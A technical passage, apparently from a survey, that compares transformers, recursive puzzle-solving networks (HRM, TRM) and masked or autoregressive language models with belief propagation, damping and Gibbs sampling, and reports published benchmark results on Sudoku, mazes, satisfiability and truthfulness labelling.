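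The layer adds the corrections, whereas belief propagation multiplies messages, so the layer's estimate is too confident when the tokens agree. The table gives the probability of the matching state after a run of identical tokens, for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

| Tokens in a row | Sum of corrections | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
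| Many | 0.926 | 0.818 |

With more informative tokens, the sum can exceed 1, and when α is 0.8 it reaches 1.37 after a long run. After attention, the feed-forward network bends the estimates to closely match the correct distributions. This step is much less well understood. The team can predict where each sequence starts and ends up, but has no formula for the transformation in between.

The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a token's correction should change sign with every step, but attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with one head learned only part of the correct structure and predicted worse. A second head solved the problem, since one head could cover the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. Because the theory predicted how many heads the network needs, it is more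 convincing than an explanation fitted after looking at the network. The formula matched best for α between 0.2 and 0.6, with gradually larger deviations outside that range.

The main analysis covers one attention layer and this one family of processes. In this setting, the network computes nearly the same posterior as belief propagation, but it first adds up the tokens' separate effects and then corrects for their interaction.

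### Matching known posteriors

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, used larger networks and a wider range of models. They call their tests "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the correct posterior is known exactly and every sequence comes from a new random model, so the networks cannot memorise the answers.

In one test, the network sees some pairs from a hidden, random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The best prediction for a new input gives equal probability to every output not yet used. In another test, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. The Markov model's probabilities appear at the start of the input, so the network has to use them as it reads.

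Their main measure is the gap between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact posterior. Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters had an average gap of 0.003 bits on the mappings and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov models. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so the team also compared the distributions directly and found them nearly identical. On the hidden Markov models, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.00011 nats. Relabelling the hidden states barely changed the error.

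The network was less accurate on sequences longer than the 20 observations it was trained on. The gap rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50. The team sees the smooth rise as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive rule instead of a calculation for a fixed length. The gap at 50 is still small, but it is nearly 400 times the gap at 20, so whatever rule the network learned holds only approximately beyond its training length. Without attention in the top two layers, the gap was 0.0016 bits at 20 observations but 1.79 at 50, so late attention mattered mainly for longer sequences.

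Belief propagation's forward pass needs one sequential step per observation, so this nine-layer transformer cannot have used one layer per step for 50 observations. One alternative is to multiply the steps' tables together in pairs, then multiply those products in pairs, and so on, which would take six rounds. The experiments do not show whether the network does this. Tests of its internal parts did suggest that attention selects the relevant information and the feed-forward networks do most of the numerical updating.

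Networks without attention can also do well on these tasks. The team compared architectures of broadly similar size on hidden Markov models. A Mamba network, which reads tokens in order and updates a state of fixed size, had an error of 0.024 bits, and a transformer had 0.049. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had 0.41, about as bad as a network that cannot exchange information between positions. The transformer that the team had optimised for the task was almost the same size as the one in this comparison, but its error was 0.000075 bits. So the training setup matters a great deal, and more tuning might change the ranking of architectures.

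These experiments support the claim that transformers trained on data from a simple graphical model can learn to give nearly exact posteriors. They are weaker evidence about how the transformers compute them. Belief propagation is exact on these problems, so any network that has learned the correct posterior will agree with it, whatever its internal steps. Models with loops would distinguish a network that runs belief propagation from one that finds the correct posterior another way, because belief propagation makes characteristic errors there, such as giving 0.847 for the first field in the triangle. These studies did not test the trained transformers on such models.

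### Language models trained on text

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true graphical model or the correct posterior, so the same comparison is impossible. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) instead checked whether six families of language models, including Llama-3, Mistral and DeepSeek, show the same internal patterns as their small networks. They do not claim that these models compute true posteriors for natural language.

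In the small networks, the last layer's value vectors lay along a curve ordered by the uncertainty of the prediction. In the language models, they also had a main direction that correlated with the entropy of the next token. With prompts from many subjects, the first two directions explained about 99% of the variation in these vectors in the small model Pythia-410M but only about 15% in Mistral, below the team's threshold of 30%. With prompts from a single subject, they explained roughly 70% to 95%.

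Attention usually narrowed from layer to layer, as it had in the small networks. Its entropy fell by about 86% in models with full attention, but by only about 5% in a DeepSeek model that compresses the keys and values.

For one task, the team could calculate the posterior. Each prompt contained up to eight words labelled as positive or negative, followed by a new word to label. As the number of examples changed, the models' internal states moved along the main direction, and their position correlated with the entropy of the posterior. This shows that the models track how much evidence the prompt contains, at least on a simple counting problem. But any model that gives sensible probabilities has to represent its uncertainty somewhere, so this finding is not specific evidence for belief propagation. The team did not identify variables, factors or messages inside the models.

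They also tested whether Pythia-410M uses the direction. Removing it disrupted the internal pattern of uncertainty, while removing a random direction did not. But the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not get correspondingly worse. They conclude that the model's uncertainty can be read from this direction, but that the computation is spread more widely.

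## Recursive networks as iteration towards a fixed point

An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, whereas belief propagation repeats one rule until its messages settle. Looped transformers are closer to belief propagation because they apply the same block of layers several times before producing an output. Recursive reasoning networks take this repetition furthest, running a small network many times, often hundreds, on its own hidden state and draft answer. They are the main case that Komisarczyk and colleagues compare with older inference algorithms.

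### A scratchpad and a draft answer

In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. It keeps two states, each with one vector per cell of the grid. The scratchpad zL changes at every step, and the draft answer zH changes once every few steps. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, write the updates as

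zL ← fL(zH + zL + x)

zH ← fH(zH + zL)

Here x encodes the puzzle, fL and fH are small transformers, and an output layer reads the answer from zH.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network f for both updates and has at most 7 million parameters. With y for the draft answer and z for the scratchpad, one pass of TRM repeats the following two steps three times:

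z ← f(x, y, z), six times in a row

y ← f(y, z), once

Each pass applies f 21 times, which amounts to 42 layers. The next pass starts from the states the last one reached. After 16 passes, a puzzle has gone through 672 layers, although the network has weights for only two.

To save memory, TRM backpropagates through only the last of the three repetitions, and HRM through only the final update of each state. After every pass, the training program compares the draft answer with the solution, adjusts the weights and continues from the current states, which it treats as constants. This is called deep supervision because every pass has its own target. A small extra output estimates whether the current answer is right, and a puzzle leaves the training batch once that estimate is high enough.

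The usual test is Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9 × 9 puzzles with 1,000 for training and 422,786 for testing. An answer counts as correct only if all 81 cells are right. HRM solved 55.0% and TRM 87.4%. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) starts with an ordinary network and adds one feature at a time to find out what produces such scores.

| Network | Parameters | Layers applied | Test puzzles solved |
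|---|---|---|---|
| 42 different layers | 105.6 million | 42 | 2.6% |
| Two layers, repeated 21 times | 5.0 million | 42 | 32.6% |
| The same, with 16 supervised passes | 5.0 million | 672 | 74.7% |
| Scratchpad and answer updated at different speeds | 5.0 million | 672 | 76.5% |
| Learned halting during training | 5.0 million | 672 | 84.8% |

The ordinary network solved 93.8% of its training puzzles, so it could memorise them, but almost nothing it learned carried over to new ones. Most of the gain comes from repeating the same weights with supervision along the way. The two speeds that gave HRM its name add less than two points. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a recurrent transformer of HRM's size but without the two speeds solved 51.4% of 500 held-out puzzles at its best checkpoint, not far below HRM's published score.

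### How this could be belief propagation

Sudoku can be written as a factor graph with 81 variables, each with nine possible values, and 27 factors, one for every row, column and 3 × 3 box. A factor has weight 1 if its nine cells are all different and 0 otherwise, and the clues are observed variables. Loopy belief propagation would apply one local rule repeatedly on this graph and read the answer from a fixed point.

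TRM also applies the same rule at every step, uses the clues at every scratchpad update, and reads its answer from the state where it stops, but its rule is not local. In the version that does best on Sudoku, a layer mixes all 81 cells with weights that depend on their positions, and the network has to learn from examples that a cell interacts with only 20 others. The architecture doesn't make the vectors behave like messages, and it has no equivalent of the exclusion rule.

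How the states change over time also suggests that distance matters little. Any two Sudoku cells are at most two shared units apart, while the paths in the 30 × 30 mazes are more than 110 cells long, so a strictly local rule would need many more rounds for the mazes. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026), however, HRM's and TRM's estimates of their own correctness changed early for mazes and over more steps for Sudoku.

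### Recursive inference machines

Komisarczyk and colleagues don't claim that TRM runs belief propagation. Their framework, the recursive inference machine, extends the inference machines of Ross and colleagues, which learned to predict messages without any factors. It has three parts:

- The solver proposes a new scratchpad, given the puzzle, the current answer and the earlier scratchpad.
- The generator proposes a new answer from the sequence of scratchpads.
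- The reweighter combines each proposal with earlier values and passes on the result.

The solver runs T times for every run of the generator, and this cycle repeats N times. If the reweighter leaves every proposal unchanged, the model is HRM when the solver and generator are separate networks and TRM when they share one.

They compare this with sequential Monte Carlo, which represents a distribution by a set of weighted guesses called particles. Suppose we draw ten particles for the first field of the chain, x1, by tossing a fair coin, and five come out plus. The trap gives each plus particle a weight of 4 and each minus particle a weight of 1, so plus has 20/25 = 0.80 of the total weight, which is the correct marginal. The algorithm then extends each particle by drawing x2 given its x1, and the weighted share of plus at x2 is 0.65 on average, which is also correct. In general, a particle's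 weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal, the distribution it was drawn from. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm resamples, copying the heavy ones and dropping the light ones.

Komisarczyk and colleagues argue that HRM and TRM "effectively implement the proposal but omit the weighting term", and that errors in the proposals therefore go uncorrected. To test this, they added two kinds of reweighter to TRM. One is a moving average,

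new state = α·proposal + (1 − α)·old state

where a small trained layer computes α from the proposal. The other is a transformer block that attends to the whole history of states. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with two attempts allowed on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are grid puzzles whose rule the solver has to infer from two or three examples.

| Reweighter | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
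|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRM) | 87.16 | 85.3 | 44.38 | 7.4 |
| Learned moving average | 89.34 | 87.0 | 47.5 | 11.3 |
| Transformer over the history | 80.21 | 87.7 | 47.13 | 7.1 |

They conclude that networks with a reweighter consistently do better, but the transformer lost seven points on Sudoku-Extreme and a little on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest the transformer overfits on Sudoku, where the latest state contains nearly all the relevant information, and helps on mazes because getting out of a dead end requires the history of earlier states.

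Averaging with a fixed α also lowered accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme. The network solved 82.76% of the puzzles with α = 0.8, 85.29% with 0.6, 80.26% with 0.4 and 74.52% with 0.2. With constants learned in training it solved 84.27%. Some of these differences may come from chance in training, since α = 0.8 is closest to plain TRM but did worse than 0.6. The paper gives a single score for each setting, which makes it hard to judge a gain of two points.

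### A weight or a damping factor

In sequential Monte Carlo, only the relative weights of particles matter. TRM follows a single trajectory, and a lone particle always has all the weight, so weighting would change nothing. Computing a weight also requires a target distribution and a proposal with known probabilities. TRM's updates are deterministic, and Komisarczyk and colleagues define no target for the puzzle networks, although they do for a variant that handles noisy medical tables.

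A moving average of old and new states is the same operation as damping in belief propagation. It therefore does not change the fixed points of a given update, even when α varies with the state, as it does in the learned version. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović et al., 2026) also proves that averaging with a small enough constant α makes nearby states converge to a fixed point if every eigenvalue of the update's Jacobian at that point has a real part below 1. The same condition determines whether damping can help loopy belief propagation.

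Damping slows the iteration, which may explain why small fixed values of α hurt. With α = 0.2, the starting scratchpad still makes up 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 of the average after six updates. A learned α can be near 1 when a proposal is useful and near 0 when it isn't, like the gates in older recurrent networks, which Komisarczyk and colleagues cite as a precedent. The rest of the network trained together with the gate, so its update rule changed too, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of better proposals from that of better averaging.

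Running several copies in parallel and scoring each one comes closer to using weighted particles. The *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) adds random noise to the answer state after every pass, runs many copies, and keeps the one with the highest score from the halting output. According to Salvatori and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of an already trained TRM on Sudoku-Extreme from 87% to 98%. The score isn't an importance weight, because it is a learned guess about whether the answer is right and the program uses it only once, at the end.

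### When the state settles on a wrong answer

HRM's training rests on the assumption that its state reaches a fixed point. If z* = F(z*), the effect of a parameter θ on z* is

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state. HRM's developers drop the inverse, so that they only have to backpropagate through one step. With a single number as the state and J = 0.5, the true effect is twice what this shortcut gives. The shortcut is a good approximation if J is small, but the formula itself is valid only if the state has stopped moving.

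Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether HRM stays at a solution once it reaches one. On hard test puzzles, its answer no longer changed once it was right. But when given nearly finished grids, with only a row or a single cell missing, the same network kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time and sometimes never found the one missing digit. Belief propagation would fill that cell in one round. The training set contained only very hard puzzles, so HRM had little training in staying near a solution. Adding easier copies of the puzzles to the training set, with some of the hidden cells revealed, removed these failures and raised the score on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

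Ren and Liu found that HRM's error on an individual puzzle usually stays flat for many passes and then drops to zero in one. Averaging over many puzzles hides these sudden drops, so the error appears to fall smoothly from pass to pass. While the error is flat, the state often hovers near a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong grid. Some runs eventually leave it and others never do. In one puzzle that they mapped, a clear boundary separated a right fixed point from a wrong one. Starting the state nearer the right one led to the solution in one or two passes, and starting it nearer the wrong one trapped it for a long time or permanently.

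Loopy belief propagation behaves similarly on the five attractive fields, where a slight bias in the initial messages determines which of two wrong answers it reaches. This behaviour is much better explained than HRM's, because stable fixed points of belief propagation are local minima of the Bethe free energy. For HRM, Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes of its current grid, and found that the wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of that count. They think it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises any such quantity.

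Their remedies all give the network more attempts. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku gives an equivalent puzzle, since the digits are only labels. Running HRM on nine relabelled copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote among the runs that halted raised its score to 73.2%. Voting among ten checkpoints from one training run gave 64.2%. Combining all the remedies, including the easier training puzzles, gave 96.9%.

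The gain from relabelling also shows that HRM isn't running belief propagation on Sudoku's factor graph. The factors treat all digits alike, so belief propagation would give the same answer to every relabelled copy, and voting among the copies would change nothing.

### Networks built to settle

Several designs from 2026 make convergence an explicit goal. Huang and colleagues describe the possible outcomes as attractors, which are states or small sets of states that nearby states move towards. To make the right attractor easier to reach, they trained a TRM-like network from random starting states, added a little noise at every step, and used light damping, keeping 5% of the old state. At test time, the network solved 86.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 16 passes, 93.0% with 64 passes, and 99.8% with 128 restarts of 64 passes each.

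To choose among restarts, they took the run whose state was changing least at the end. This worked better than a majority vote only for networks trained with random starts, and it worked best when training also included the noise. In an ordinary TRM, the most settled run may have settled on a wrong grid, so a majority vote can work better. Convergence is also only a rough guide to accuracy in belief propagation.

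Movahedi and colleagues removed the separate scratchpad and repeatedly updated a single state until its relative change per step fell below 0.1. If the change stopped shrinking, the program increased the damping. Their network solved 94.2% of puzzles in one run and spent more steps on harder ones. Es'kin and Smorkalov instead added terms to the training loss that push the network towards a stable resting state. They report 93.7% with 5 million parameters and 85.4% with 260,000.

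A small change per step doesn't guarantee that a fixed point is near. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) ran the public version of Movahedi and colleagues' network on 1,000 puzzles. It solved 89% of them, but it never stopped close to a fixed point. The median change per step was still 3.1% of the state's size. On one puzzle they examined closely, the update had a pair of eigenvalues of size 1.04, so small disturbances grew a little at every step. The damping in use when the program stopped was too light to prevent this. The answer was still right because the output layer picks the most likely digit, and the state can keep circling without changing that choice.

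Their own network has a state that is much more like a set of beliefs. Every cell holds a probability distribution over the nine digits, together with 16 extra entries that serve as memory. One step is

p ← (1 − β)·p + β·softmax(f(p, x))

with β = 0.7 on Sudoku, and the clues stay fixed at probability 1. The set of all such distributions is bounded, closed and convex, and the update maps it continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem at least one fixed point exists whatever the weights. The same argument applies to belief propagation with positive factors. It doesn't show that there is only one fixed point or that the iteration will reach it, and on a few puzzles the network settled on a stable but wrong grid.

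The state consists of beliefs, but the function f that updates them is a transformer instead of the sum-product rule. It reads all the cells and has no factors or exclusion rule. Adding Sudoku's rules to the final readout, by requiring each digit's probabilities to sum to 1 in every row, column and box, hardly changed the score (94.99% against 94.95% on a sample of 23,680 puzzles). On mazes, a similar constraint, which forces the answer to form a connected flow from goal to start, raised accuracy from 92.0% to 96.0%.

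*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) replaces simple repetition with a numerical solver that searches for the fixed point directly, starting from the output of an ordinary transformer. The table gives the published results for one run per puzzle.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM (Jolicoeur-Martineau) | 5 or 7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% |
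| Attractors with a solver (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad) | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Attractors with random starts (Huang and colleagues) | 5 million | 93.0% | not reported |
| Contraction (Es'kin and Smorkalov) | 5 million | 93.7% | not given at this size |
| Fixed-point halting (Movahedi and colleagues) | 7 million | 94.2% | 87.0% |
| Beliefs as the state (Daulbaev and colleagues) | 7 million | 95.1% | 92.0% |

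The differences among the last few rows are small compared with the uncertainty in the numbers. When Movahedi and colleagues tried to reproduce the 91.4% for the network with a solver, they got 71.4%. The networks also use very different amounts of computation, with Daulbaev and colleagues allowing up to 35,000 steps per puzzle.

High scores on this benchmark are weak evidence that a network computes marginals. Every puzzle has a single solution, so the true marginal of each cell assigns probability 1 to one digit. A network that finds the solution by any method therefore matches the marginals perfectly.

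### How far the untrained algorithm gets

Belief propagation needs no training on Sudoku, because the rules supply the factors. A factor's table has 9⁹ entries, about 387 million, but a program can compute the factor's messages by tracking which of the 512 possible sets of digits the cells processed so far have used.

If a digit's belief reaches exactly zero, the algorithm has ruled it out correctly. Copying the solution onto every copy of a cell in the computation tree satisfies all the copied factors, so the right digit always keeps some weight. Belief propagation therefore solves any puzzle that can be solved by repeated elimination within single rows, columns and boxes. The hardest puzzles can't be solved this way. Several digits survive in some cells, and their beliefs are loopy approximations, so choosing the digit with the largest belief can produce a wrong grid. A program could then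 fix one cell, much as survey propagation fixes variables one by one, run the messages again, and back up after a contradiction.

The choice of graph matters even for easy deductions. Suppose a row has three open cells, two of which can only be 1 or 2, while the third can be 1, 2 or 3, so the third must be 3. With one factor for the whole row, belief propagation finds this with certainty in one round. If the graph instead has a factor for each pair of cells, requiring the two to differ, each of the first two cells sends the third a message with weights 1/2, 1/2 and 1 for the digits 1, 2 and 3. The products are 1/4, 1/4 and 1, so the belief in 3 is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. Further rounds don't change this belief, although both graphs have the same solutions.

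Other untrained local rules can solve the hardest puzzles. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a network with one unit for every digit in every cell and no gradient training. It gets Sudoku's rules by counting which combinations occur in 1,000 solved grids. These rules include 7,290 prohibitions, one for each digit and each of the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box. Each rule has a multiplier that grows while the grid violates it, so the network cannot settle on a grid that breaks a rule. The method solved all 1,000 puzzles in a sample from Sudoku-Extreme, in a median of about 47,000 updates and a tenth of a second on one processor core. The updates are local, but the method isn't belief propagation and doesn't estimate marginals.

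### Tiny Recursive Message Passing

Salvatori and colleagues train a recursive network in the same way as TRM, but give it the graph that TRM has to learn. Of the recursive networks here, theirs is the closest in structure to loopy belief propagation. They compare two graphs for Sudoku. The factor graph has nodes for the 81 cells and the 27 units, and cells communicate only through units. The peer graph has no unit nodes and links each cell directly to the 20 others that share a unit with it.

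All cells share one small update module. In each round, a cell v with memory h(v) processes the message m(w→v) from every neighbour w, averages the results, and updates its memory:

e(w) = MLP(h(v), m(w→v))

h(v) ← GRU(average of e(w), clue, answer; h(v))

MLP is a small feed-forward network, and GRU is a standard recurrent unit that controls how much of its memory to overwrite. The cell then sends the same message, a linear function of h(v), to all its neighbours. A unit in the factor graph sends a separate message back to each cell, computed from that cell's message and a sum over all nine cells. After several rounds, a second, smaller recurrent unit updates the cell's answer, which corresponds to y in TRM.

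A unit could learn to subtract a cell's own contribution from the sum, as the exclusion rule requires. A cell can't exclude a unit's contribution, because it sends the same message to all its units, and the units have no memory with which to remove their earlier messages when these return. The messages also don't have to represent probabilities. Still, the variables and neighbourhoods are known in advance, and swapping two rows within a band of boxes or transposing the grid rearranges the update's results in the same way. The network needs extra training examples only to learn that digits can be relabelled.

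With 16,000 parameters, both graphs reach about 99% on a sample of 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and training takes as little as ten minutes on one graphics processor. With 32,000 parameters, the peer-graph network solved 98.7% in a single run and 99.9% when the halting output was used to choose among 64 noisy runs. With 6,000 parameters, accuracy fell to about 54%. An older recurrent relational network with the same graph and 32,000 parameters reached 13.2% when Salvatori and colleagues trained it by backpropagating through the whole run. Message passing on the right graph is evidently not enough, and TRM's supervised passes make most of the difference.

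Training through only the last rounds lowers accuracy more on some graphs than on others. A cell's message reaches another cell in one round in the peer graph and in two in the factor graph, so the same number of backpropagated rounds covers half as many exchanges between cells in the factor graph. In one comparison of networks with 16,000 parameters, the peer graph reached 97.5% when training covered the last five rounds and 98.3% with ten, while the factor graph reached 85.3% and 95.7%. These runs used a lattice, a list of the digits still possible in each cell that the program shortens after every pass. Without it, training through only a few rounds did much worse. After 150,000 training steps, networks with 27 rounds per pass solved 15.8% of the validation puzzles when training covered three rounds, 41.4% with 18 and 87.2% with all 27.

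The lattice works like the zeros in belief propagation, since a digit removed from the list never comes back. Belief propagation's zeros are always right, but here a trained output decides which digits to remove, and it can be wrong. After each pass the program also fills one randomly chosen cell with a digit drawn from the network's probabilities. If a cell runs out of digits or the network detects a conflict, the program starts again from the original puzzle. Much of the method is therefore a search that uses the network's guesses.

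The factor graph's advantage is that its modules work on puzzles of any size. On the N-queens puzzle, where N queens must be placed on a board so that none attacks another, the factor-graph network trained on 10 × 10 boards and completed 63% of 16 × 16 boards. The older type of network completed 26% at best. The graph for mazes also lets the same weights work at any size. A network trained on 30 × 30 mazes solved 81% of 90 × 90 mazes and 47% of 120 × 120 mazes when it ran for 2,048 passes. Its halting output transferred less well. On the larger mazes, it often stopped the network too early and could no longer be used to pick the right run from several.

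Salvatori and colleagues also tested satisfiability, with variables in place of cells and clauses in place of units. The table gives the percentage of formulas with three variables per clause that each method solved. The networks trained on formulas of 40 to 200 variables, and the larger formulas had 200 to 300. The last column comes from a separate benchmark with its own training set. NeuroSAT, an earlier message-passing network, has 430,000 parameters, while the new network has 65,000.

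| Method | 40–200 variables | 200–300 variables | Mixed benchmark, up to 256 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 41.6 | 11.3 | 84.5 |
| New network, one run | 42.8 | 17.7 | 83.6 |
| New network, best of 64 runs | 63.2 | 44.8 | 90.9 |
| New network with a lattice | 76.1 | 29.5 | 95.6 |

A single run is about as good as NeuroSAT on formulas of the sizes seen in training and better on larger ones. Bigger gains come from making many attempts, or from using the lattice version, which checks the clauses as it runs and repairs the ones that fail. All these formulas are far smaller than the ones survey propagation solved without training.

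### Loops in language models

Some language models now repeat layers too. In September 2026, reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, applying some of its layers more than once for each token. Earlier open models did the same on a smaller scale. Ouro, which has up to 2.6 billion parameters, repeats its layers four times, and Huginn, which has 3.5 billion, was trained with an average of about 32 repetitions. TRM, a network for solving puzzles, applies its layers 336 times in a standard run.

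Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad explain why the number of loops is so small. Backpropagating through every loop takes a lot of memory, and training a looped model can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times larger. Running more loops after training than during it often makes the answers worse, which suggests that the iteration has not reached a fixed point, where further steps would change nothing. They also cite an analysis by Hugh Blayney and colleagues, who found that the hidden state for most tokens eventually converges, so a model that runs only a few loops may stop too early.

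The belief-state network of Daulbaev and colleagues shows how much the number of steps can matter. They trained a language model of 201 million parameters in the same way, with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position and 24 steps per prediction. On a set of easy science questions, it answered 32.0% correctly after one step, 28.4% after eight and 51.9% after 24. The intermediate states are valid probability distributions at every step, but they gave no better answers than the first step did until the model had run for more than eight steps.

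Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad save memory by solving for the fixed point and backpropagating through one step, as HRM does. Their model with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text. Their solver begins from a starting point supplied by a transformer. During training, this starting point moved closer and closer to the fixed point, until they could remove the solver at test time with little loss in performance, so the iteration in that model was mainly useful for training.

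## Neural networks as the conditionals of a Gibbs sampler

Gibbs sampling needs only the full conditional of each variable. In the triangle of fields, these came from the factors. A neural network that has learned to predict a hidden variable from the rest can also provide them, so the sampler doesn't need the factors. The sampler repeatedly hides a variable, runs the network and draws a new value from its output. As in any dependency network, the conditionals may be incompatible, and the sampler may mix slowly.

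### Masked language models

Masked language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, are the obvious candidates for the conditionals. They are trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the tokens on both sides. For sampling, each position in the text is a variable with about 30,000 possible values.

In *BERT Has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (2019), Alex Wang and Kyunghyun Cho used BERT's conditionals for Gibbs sampling and obtained fluent text. They also argued that BERT is a Markov random field, a joint distribution built from factors, in which the log-weight of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities that BERT gives each token when the others are visible. Cho later published a correction, because Gibbs sampling with BERT's conditionals does not draw from that distribution.

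Multiplying the conditionals together counts the link between two fields twice, because both conditionals contain it. For example, if two fields are joined by a link of weight 3, each agrees with the other with probability 3/4, so Gibbs sampling makes them agree 3/4 of the time. The product of the two conditionals gives an agreeing pair a weight of 9/16 and a disagreeing pair a weight of 1/16, so after normalizing, the fields agree with probability 0.9.

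BERT's conditionals do not belong to any other joint distribution either. For each of five masked models, Sana and colleagues ran 300 trials in which they changed two tokens of a text in both possible orders, as in the earlier test with two fields. The odds from the two orders typically differed by a factor of about 1.9 for BERT-base and 2.2 for BERT-large. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two later masked models, fell in between. The larger versions were no more consistent than the smaller ones. Gibbs sampling with BERT still converges to a unique distribution, but the only known way to sample from it is to run the chain.

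### Traps in text

The temperature, a number that divides the network's scores before they become probabilities, affects how quickly the text in such a run becomes independent of its starting text. At temperature 1, the sampler uses the network's own conditionals. Sana and colleagues started pairs of RoBERTa runs from unrelated web passages. Both runs in a pair redrew the same position at each step, with their random numbers coordinated as in the argument for Dobrushin's condition. The two texts soon became identical at temperatures above roughly 1.5 to 2, but typically still differed after 10,000 steps at lower temperatures. This threshold was higher for longer texts.

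Dobrushin's condition gives no useful guarantee for BERT. It requires the influences on each token to add up to less than 1. Even at temperature 10, far above the temperatures at which BERT writes coherent text, the influences on one token in a 14-token sentence added up to at least 1.04. Sana and colleagues suspect that the sampler mixes faster than the bound suggests because it spends most of its time in incoherent text, where tokens barely constrain one another. If so, the settings that speed up mixing also make the output worse.

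When runs mixed slowly at temperature 1, they were stuck on one sentence. In 30 BERT runs of 10,000 steps, the team found 17 traps, stretches in which the text's meaning hardly changed. The traps lasted 671 steps on average. The longest lasted 4,950 steps and was a string of 15 full stops, each with a probability of at least 0.997 given the others. Another run stayed for 650 steps on "it has been used as the theme song for jesus christ superstar". The triangle with links of weight 99 also mixed slowly, because each variable almost always matched its neighbours. In 13 of the 17 traps, however, at least one token was not the network's first choice, and the rest of the sentence still kept the text from changing much.

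The team also examined texts of 100 tokens with exactly 90 exclamation marks. In all 200 samples, at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, the next redraw was more likely to add an exclamation mark than to remove one. If this holds for every such text, the time to escape the region grows exponentially with text length.

The team also tracked how far each text moved from its starting passage, using vectors that represent the texts' meanings. At temperature 1, BERT's texts moved away in a way that the team considers consistent with fast mixing. But the trapped runs used the same temperature, and a run can lose its original subject and then spend thousands of steps on a single sentence, so this drift is only weak evidence of mixing.

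### Large Language Gibbs

Models such as Llama predict each token only from the tokens before it, so they can't directly fill a gap in the middle of a text. Choi and colleagues (ICML 2026) solve this by always putting the gap last. Their variables are whole quantities, such as a cat's age, breed and coat, instead of tokens. The model can write all the starting values in one go. To redraw a randomly chosen variable, the program writes the other variables and their values into the prompt in a new random order, then adds the chosen variable's name at the end. The model completes the prompt with one of the allowed values.

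The random order matters because a language model's answer depends on how the prompt arranges the facts. Drawing a new order at every step and then sampling a value is the same as sampling from the model's average prediction over all orders.

Every allowed value has positive probability, so, as in a dependency network, the chain has a unique long-run distribution even though the conditionals disagree. Choi and colleagues give two conditions under which this distribution equals the one the model produces by writing out all the variables once in random order. The first is that the probability the model gives to the text of the other variables does not depend on their order. The second is that the joint probability of all the values, averaged over orders, is the same whichever variable comes last. They stress that neither condition holds in general.

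When the conditions fail, Gibbs sampling can produce a different distribution from a single pass. Suppose a model fills in two fields in random order, each with plus or minus. It makes the first field plus with probability 0.9, then makes the second agree with the first with probability 0.75. In a single pass, the second field is plus with probability 0.7, so averaged over the two orders, each field is plus 80% of the time. Gibbs sampling uses only the model's predictions of one field given the other. These treat plus and minus alike, so each field ends up plus half the time. Gibbs sampling therefore helps if the model's predictions in context are better than its first guesses.

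Drawing random numbers is a simple test of this. When asked for one number at a time, Llama-3.1-8B badly distorted both a uniform distribution over 0 to 99 and a normal distribution. When it wrote 256 numbers in one go, the overall distribution improved, but each number depended on earlier ones. Gibbs sampling over 16 numbers was more accurate than asking for one at a time and left less dependence between numbers than writing 256 in one go. The benefit was less clear for a distribution with two separate peaks. Versions of the model trained to follow instructions had biases that Gibbs sampling only partly removed.

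The largest gains came from labelling claims as true or false. The claims were answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each prompt contained 64 claims, each claim's label was a variable, and the final answer was a majority vote over 25 samples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two models without instruction training.

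| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama 8B | TruthfulQA, OLMo 32B | GSM8K, Llama 8B | GSM8K, OLMo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim separately | 58.8 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 60.4 |
| One pass, fixed order | 71.4 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
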